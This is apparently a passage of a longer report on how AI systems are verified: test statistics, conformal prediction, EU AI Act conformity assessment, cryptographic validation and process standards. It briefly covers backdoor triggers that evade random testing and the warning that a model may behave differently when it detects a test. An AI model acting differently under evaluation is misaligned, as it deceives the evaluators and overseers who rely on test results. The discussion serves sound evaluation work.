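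*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to check much larger training runs. The model's maker would commit to intermediate results during training, devices on the network would record traffic between the machines, and auditors would demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. These proofs would cover the GPU's actual floating-point calculations, whereas existing zero-knowledge proofs of training cover fixed-point copies of them. The researchers estimate that the system would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built it, and the proposal lists thirteen unsolved problems.

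## What a finite set of tests can establish

Few deployers can check how a model was trained, so most of their evidence about its behaviour comes from tests. As in the earlier example of 1,000 correctly sorted letters, a test run with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence, though that limit is often higher than people expect.

### A run without failures

Suppose the hospital tests its sorter on n letters drawn at random from its post, and the sorter gets them all right. If the true failure rate is p, each letter passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

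(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 letters, the limit is 0.1%.

A hospital that receives 300 letters a day could accept that limit, since it means at most about two missorted letters a week. For a service with ten million requests a day, the same limit allows 10,000 failures a day. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, the service would need to pass about 30 million tests without a failure.

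The 95% confidence level means that if a team used this method on many models, the limit would be too low for at most 5% of them. The limit also covers only the failures that the grader detects. Many teams use a second language model as the grader, and if it misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

### Runs with some failures

The same reasoning works when the model fails a few tests. The exact Clopper-Pearson method finds the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

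| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

Many evaluators instead use a bell-curve approximation, which takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. It works well with thousands of tests but badly with few. If a model passes all 20 questions in a test, the standard error is zero, so the approximate interval has zero width, while the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 14%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

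Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals are wider than necessary on average. That is good advice for estimating accuracy, but the exact method is safer for a guarantee because its confidence never falls below the stated level. The Python library SciPy calculates both Wilson and exact intervals.

### Picking the best result

These limits assume one model and one planned test. Suppose the hospital's engineers fine-tune 20 versions of the sorter, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each on a separate set of 3,000 letters. Any one version has a 5% chance of a clean run, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean run is 64%. If the engineers deploy that version and report only its result, their claim of 95% confidence is wrong. Some of the privacy audits described earlier made the same mistake with attack thresholds.

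One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the versions. Each then gets 0.25%, which raises the limit after 3,000 clean tests from 0.1% to 0.2%. Another remedy is to choose the best version on one set of letters and test only that version on a new set.

Retesting a single model until it passes has a similar effect. A sorter with a failure rate of 0.1% will take 20 attempts on average to get a clean run, if each attempt uses new letters. Counting the failures from every attempt largely solves this. If the engineers correct each failure and rerun the same letters, a clean run shows little except that the sorter now handles those letters.

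*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from NAAIMES, an AI measurement network of nine countries and the European Union. It calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With 3,000 letters, that leaves 600 to 900 for the final test, so a clean run gives a limit of 0.3% to 0.5%. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a team that needs a low limit should keep more letters for the final test.

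### Tests that resemble each other

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 letters are 300 letters in ten wordings each, and the sorter always treats all ten wordings of a letter the same way, the hospital has in effect run only 300 tests, and the limit is 1%.

Real cases lie in between. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of similar tests and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 tests count as about 1,580 independent tests, and the limit nearly doubles to 0.19%. This correction is only a rough guide, and Kaur recommends calculating the reported figure with a statistical model of the groups.

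In Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, is unknown.

### When real inputs differ from the tests

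The most important assumption is that deployment inputs resemble the test sample. Suppose the sorter misroutes every letter in Polish, but the test sample contained none. If the hospital then opens a clinic in a Polish-speaking district and half its post arrives in Polish, the sorter will misroute that half, even though the clean test result was genuine. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two.

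An attacker deliberately breaks this link. If random letters fail 0.1% of the time, an attacker who tries 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding a failure, and the directed searches described earlier usually need far fewer attempts. The attacker can then send the letter that worked repeatedly. A planted backdoor is worse, because a random sample may never include its trigger.

Testers can respond by attacking the model themselves. When one expert writes a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, the prompts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test. Its value depends on how much more often it would succeed against an unsafe model than against a safe one. For example, if a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe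 models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of less than eight. A team therefore has to try its attacks on a model known to be vulnerable before it can interpret a failure to break its own model.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a product's weights, hidden instructions, filters or routing can change while its name stays the same, so a test report needs the date and exact version. Quantization or a faulty chat template can also make the deployed model differ from the tested one. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested.

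### Answer sets with a stated coverage rate

A limit on the failure rate describes the model as a whole. Conformal prediction instead gives each input a set of possible answers, and guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model that scores its answers. This example aims for 80% coverage:

1. The hospital takes nine letters that it did not use for training and whose correct departments it knows. These are the calibration letters.
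2. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability the sorter gave to the correct department. In order, the results are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. It multiplies 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and takes the eighth value, 0.60, as the threshold.
4. For a new letter, it lists every department whose value is at most 0.60, meaning the sorter gives it a probability of at least 40%.

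A letter scored 48% for cardiology, 42% for oncology and 10% for billing gets the set {cardiology, oncology}, and a clerk can choose between them. A letter scored 93% for cardiology gets the set {cardiology}. If no department reaches 40%, the set is empty and someone should read the letter.

The guarantee comes from ranking the ten letters' values. If the new letter comes from the same stream as the other nine, its value is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. In eight of those ten cases it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct department at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the sorter is inaccurate or its probabilities are unrealistic, but a poor sorter will tend to produce larger, less useful sets.

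The rate is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new letters. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration letters, the coverage of the hospital's particular threshold will usually be between 88% and 92%. With only nine calibration letters, it can be much further from 90%.

PyTorch users can do all this with TorchCP, an open-source library described in *TorchCP* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024). After training, a developer chooses a scoring rule, passes in the calibration data and requests a prediction set for each new input. TorchUQ also runs on PyTorch, but according to Huang and colleagues it supports only models that predict numbers. MAPIE and PUNCC also support classifiers, but they rely on NumPy and cannot use a GPU for the calculation.

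### Average coverage and coverage for each group

Average coverage can hide poor results for a minority. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still average more than 90%. On a real dataset of skin images, overall coverage met the target, but the prediction sets covered common moles more often than the target and melanomas less often. Missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than missing a common mole.

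A team can calibrate each group separately if every group has enough examples, and TorchCP has an option that does this for each correct answer. For 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine calibration letters gets no usable threshold, so its prediction sets must include every department. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) applied group-specific corrections to predictions about Alzheimer's disease. This restored coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. A team cannot extend the guarantee to every individual. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites a proof that exact coverage for each possible input is impossible without further restrictions.

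### Loss of coverage after a shift

Conformal guarantees also depend on new data resembling the calibration data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested this on eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee took models trained on data up to February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on data from February to July, and tested them on later data. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task but by more than 70 on three, and the largest drop was 77.1 points.

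Standard tests for changes in the data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, so they could not show which models were about to fail. Lee found that heavy reliance on a single input feature was a better warning sign. But the models were collections of decision trees, and the sign was much less reliable for neural networks.

A change in the mix of users can alone break the guarantee. In an experiment with 26 groups of data, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method missed its coverage target for some mixtures. Calibrating for the worst case met the target every time, but coverage was far above it, which usually means larger prediction sets.

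Some methods adjust the threshold as the correct answers become known. In Lee's experiments, one of these restored average coverage, but the sets became much less informative. The hospital could use such a method only if departments reported misrouted letters. It could also draw a new random sample at intervals and repeat the calibration. How often to check a deployed system is still an open question (NIST, 2026).

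### How evaluations of language models report uncertainty

Most published tests of language models give readers too little information to calculate these limits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The formulas above also require randomly chosen questions, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their questions that way.

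Safety tests are often too small to detect rare failures reliably. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.57%. A model that produces harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts would pass 59% of the time. The test detects common failures much better, and a model with a 1% failure rate would pass only 0.5% of the time. Comparing models takes more data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact counts of both failures and tests.

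NIST's guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider range has a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark is only a sample, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider range. NIST tested 22 language models and showed that a statistical model of question difficulty can narrow the interval, but this requires extra assumptions. A buyer usually cares about accuracy on the wider range, but that doesn't cover the hospital's letters unless they resemble the benchmark's questions.

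NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also describes general practices for running benchmarks. NAAIMES builds on that draft and advises evaluators to report intervals, run each question several times, keep full logs and check automatic graders against human judgement. It does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators must work out what failure rate a run with no failures supports. NIST has also started an evaluation programme with hidden test data to stop models from learning the answers in advance, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. The programme initially covers models that handle both images and text. Hidden questions make a score more believable, but a hospital still needs a random sample of its own post to put a limit on its own error rate.

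## How compliance is assessed

A test result or signature counts towards compliance only after someone has checked it against a requirement. For most high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, the company that sells the system will do this check itself.

### Who does the checking

Standards bodies classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC distinguishes internal (first-party) audits from external ones by second or third parties. With government approval added, a supplier may face four kinds of check:

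- In a self-assessment, the supplier examines its own product and signs a declaration.
- In a customer audit, a buyer such as the hospital examines the supplier, if it has enough bargaining power to get access.
- In accredited certification, an independent body compares the supplier with a published standard, and a national accreditation body supervises the certifier.
- Where the law requires government approval, a public authority has to agree before the product goes on sale.

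Under CEN-CENELEC's definition, an organisation can hire an outsider to do its internal audit, so an outside auditor isn't always independent. A customer should ask who commissioned a report and which requirements it covers.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Who carries it out depends mainly on what the system is for.

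Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of them, including recruitment, follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. They follow this procedure even if they have not applied any harmonised standard.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of this procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks that the development process matches the documentation. The provider could do this without rerunning the model, although the documentation must include test reports.

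Biometrics, the remaining area, has stricter rules. A provider of software that recognises faces in a crowd may assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do these assessments. If the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part. For software meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

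Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, a notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can also demand more evidence or tests, according to a point quoted by Blue Note Logic, a site that lists the Act's obligations. It can ask for the trained model itself only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The body's certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system. A hash would do this well, but the annex doesn't require one, so a customer may have no way to confirm that the deployed file is the one the body assessed.

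AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add an assessment of the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it applies harmonised standards, but the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Emergency triage software that counts as a medical device follows the medical device procedure, even though triage is on the Annex III list.

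| System | Who assesses it before sale | What cited standards change | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | The provider | They give a presumption of conformity | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for a private operator | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies the standards | They also allow self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition for the police | A public authority, or the provider if it fully applies the standards | They also allow self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
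| High-risk AI in a medical device | Whoever medical device law specifies | They give a presumption, and may affect the choice of procedure | 2 August 2028 |
| The hospital's letter sorter | Nobody, if it only sorts letters | Nothing | Not high-risk |

The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment a high-risk system needs if one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. There are exceptions for regulated products and some other uses. The Commission will delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider will pay them directly.

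A system can also count as compliant with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law. The manufacturer's declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer still needs evidence about attacks on the model.

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, so many existing systems will not be assessed. A résumé screener launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

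A provider also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This rule is practical, but it makes the description of those changes important evidence.

### The attempt to speed up the standards

CEN-CENELEC reports that in October 2025 its technical boards asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The same package of measures included the option, described earlier, of skipping the final vote.

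The plan has mostly missed its target, since EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard finished by late October 2026. DIN lists a separate project, started in October 2024, for prEN 18285, which would describe how to carry out both internal control and an assessment by a notified body.

Besides standards, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment frameworks as a cause of the postponed dates. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect.

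### What prEN 18282 requires of tests

The free sample of prEN 18282, the draft security standard, contains only the headings of the part on testing. CEN-CENELEC lists tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, leaks of confidential information, and exploitation of flaws in the model or algorithm. It then lists combined tests and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", presumably covers events, such as retraining, that require a provider to test again.

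The part on adversarial attacks has separate headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. A test result means little without the last of these, because a model may withstand an attacker who can only send it queries but fail against one who has the weights.

The acceptance criteria, which should determine whether a system passes, come last. They take up less than a page, because their heading is on page 39 with the headings for two kinds of test and the start of the next part. That leaves little room for separate thresholds for face recognition, résumé screening and medical devices, so providers will probably have to set their own criteria and show that their results meet them.

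This would fit poorly with the draft's stated aim of providing "objective criteria". A criterion is objective if two assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict. "No more than 3 of these 1,000 images change their label under this attack, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255" meets that definition, whereas "an appropriate level of resilience" leaves the threshold to each assessor. The draft also defines an adversarial example using "a small perturbation" without giving a size. A criterion about process, such as whether a provider ran every attack on its list, can be objective too, but it measures the provider's diligence rather than the model's resistance to attack.

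Principle 3 lets providers justify alternative measures, so the verdict depends even more on judgement. CEN-CENELEC would have them put the justification in the technical documentation. Allowing alternatives makes sense because, for example, a company that builds a résumé screener on a downloaded language model can't search the original training data for poison if it doesn't have that data, but it might test the finished model for known triggers.

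Under internal control, the company that writes the justification also decides whether it is good enough, and nobody outside the company has to read it before the product goes on sale. Assessment by a notified body would at least add an outside opinion.

The European Commission could still object before the standard takes legal effect. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission says its own staff will check whether each AI standard offers a guaranteed level of protection. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard with vague criteria, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

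### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the Illinois audits

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. Auditors interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation meets the standard and follows its own procedures. They don't certify that a model resists attacks, meets a given privacy bound (ε) or matches a given hash. A supplier may still offer the hospital the certificate as evidence that its AI is safe.

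The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies doing so. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between, so it can remain valid while the supplier releases several new models. The international rules for certifiers forbid using the certification mark to suggest that a product itself conforms. A hospital should therefore read the certificate's scope and ask for separate evidence about the model.

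An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Official Journal has cited a different standard, EN 18286, for quality management. In prEN 18282, an AI management system appears only in an annex of recommended controls.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors check developers against. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a vague framework will be easier to satisfy than a precise one.

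### How laboratories test cryptography

Cryptography has a much stricter system. When US federal agencies use cryptography to protect sensitive data, they need modules validated under FIPS 140-3, a NIST standard from 2019. A module is the hardware or software that does the encrypting, hashing or signing. Validation works as follows:

1. NIST publishes an exact specification of each approved algorithm.
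2. The module processes test inputs with known correct outputs. For the input "hello", for example, SHA-256 must return the hash that begins 2cf24dba. Any other answer is a failure.
3. An accredited laboratory examines the rest of the module, including how it stores keys and what it does after an error.
4. NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate for specific versions of the module.

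The module must also test each algorithm against known answers before using it. The developer has no say in what the correct answers are, and a second laboratory should get the same result.

Even this system can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers led by Matúš Nemec found that a widely used library from the chip maker Infineon chose RSA primes predictably enough that attackers could work out some of the secret keys. Products with this library had passed validation under the previous version of the standard. Their signatures were mathematically correct, so comparing them with known answers would not have exposed the problem.

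Validation is also slow, often taking more than a year. A security fix creates a new version that may need another review, so an agency may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. The same delay would be a much bigger problem for AI models, which many companies update every few months.

### Which parts of machine learning could be tested this way

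Several components described earlier have a precise enough specification for similar tests.

| Component | Possible test with a known answer | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Accept an intact model, but reject one with an altered byte, an extra file or the wrong signer | Whether the expected signer deserves trust |
| Safetensors loader | Reject a file whose header doesn't match the size of its data | Bugs that only other malformed files trigger |
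| Restricted pickle loader | Reject files that use names outside the allowlist | Whether permitted functions can do harm |
| Gradient clipping for DP-SGD | With a limit of 1, turn (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8) | Whether training clips every example |
| Privacy accounting | Return an ε close to a reference value but not below it | Whether training used the stated settings, and whether ε is small enough |
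| Robustness verifier | Refuse to certify a network with a known counterexample | Whether the permitted change matches a real threat |

The simplest test in the first row would have caught the bug in version 1.0.0 of the model-signing tool, which reported success after a failed check. A test suite would probably not have caught the 2025 flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, because testers can include only the attacks they think of.

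Privacy accounting is especially well suited to known-answer tests because the right answer is mathematical. A laboratory with reliable reference values would reject a privacy accountant that used the earlier approximate formula, which greatly underestimates VaultGemma's ε. Converting a model to a quantized format could also have a known answer if a standard specified the software, settings and build environment.

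Nobody has agreed on a comparable specification for the behaviour of a whole model. Testers can measure how often the letter sorter picks the right department, but no document defines the right answer for every letter or lists every way of misleading the sorter. It is easy to require that a model have no backdoor, but, as explained earlier, there is no general test for one. A 2024 CEN-CENELEC report on AI conformity assessment lists measurement and the practical use of definitions among the technical challenges.

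### The case for and against process standards

Supporters of process standards argue that these standards make it possible to check compliance with broad legal duties. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says EN 18286 translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

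The strongest reason to prefer assessing processes is that the field has few settled tests. Participants at NIST's January 2026 workshop on its draft Cyber AI Profile discussed how stable the document would be over time and the need for consistent AI terms. A lasting laboratory test is hard to write while experts are still settling the vocabulary. Developers can also optimise for a fixed test, as with the defence that did well under AutoAttack but lost accuracy to an attack designed against that defence.

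Requiring proofs for everything would exclude useful products, because image models with proven robustness are often much less accurate on unaltered images. Processes also cover matters that no proof about a model can, such as who may use the signing key and who responds to an incident.

Critics reply that providers can offer documents in place of evidence. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the AI Act's requirements, but an auditor of a quality system mostly sees plans and records. The auditor can confirm that a provider wrote a test plan and followed it, but not whether the tests could have exposed a weak model. This is a good reason to require test results wherever an agreed test exists, but a much weaker reason to drop process requirements elsewhere.

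In its complaint to the Ombudsman, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory claimed that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. CEN-CENELEC says its AI committee has attracted the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the Commission department involved told the group it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

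Empirical evidence on AI audits is limited, but one study suggests that a legal duty to publish them may have little effect. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Because employers have considerable discretion over whether their tools fall under the law, outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 complied with it.

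*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence on auditors' incentives, from an experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and their factories reduced pollution.

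Under the AI Act, a provider can usually choose its notified body and pays for the assessment, much as the factories did. Regulators could copy the random assignment and central payment. Repeating an assessment would be harder than having a second team measure the smoke from the same chimney, because two assessors may disagree about whether a model's security is "appropriate".
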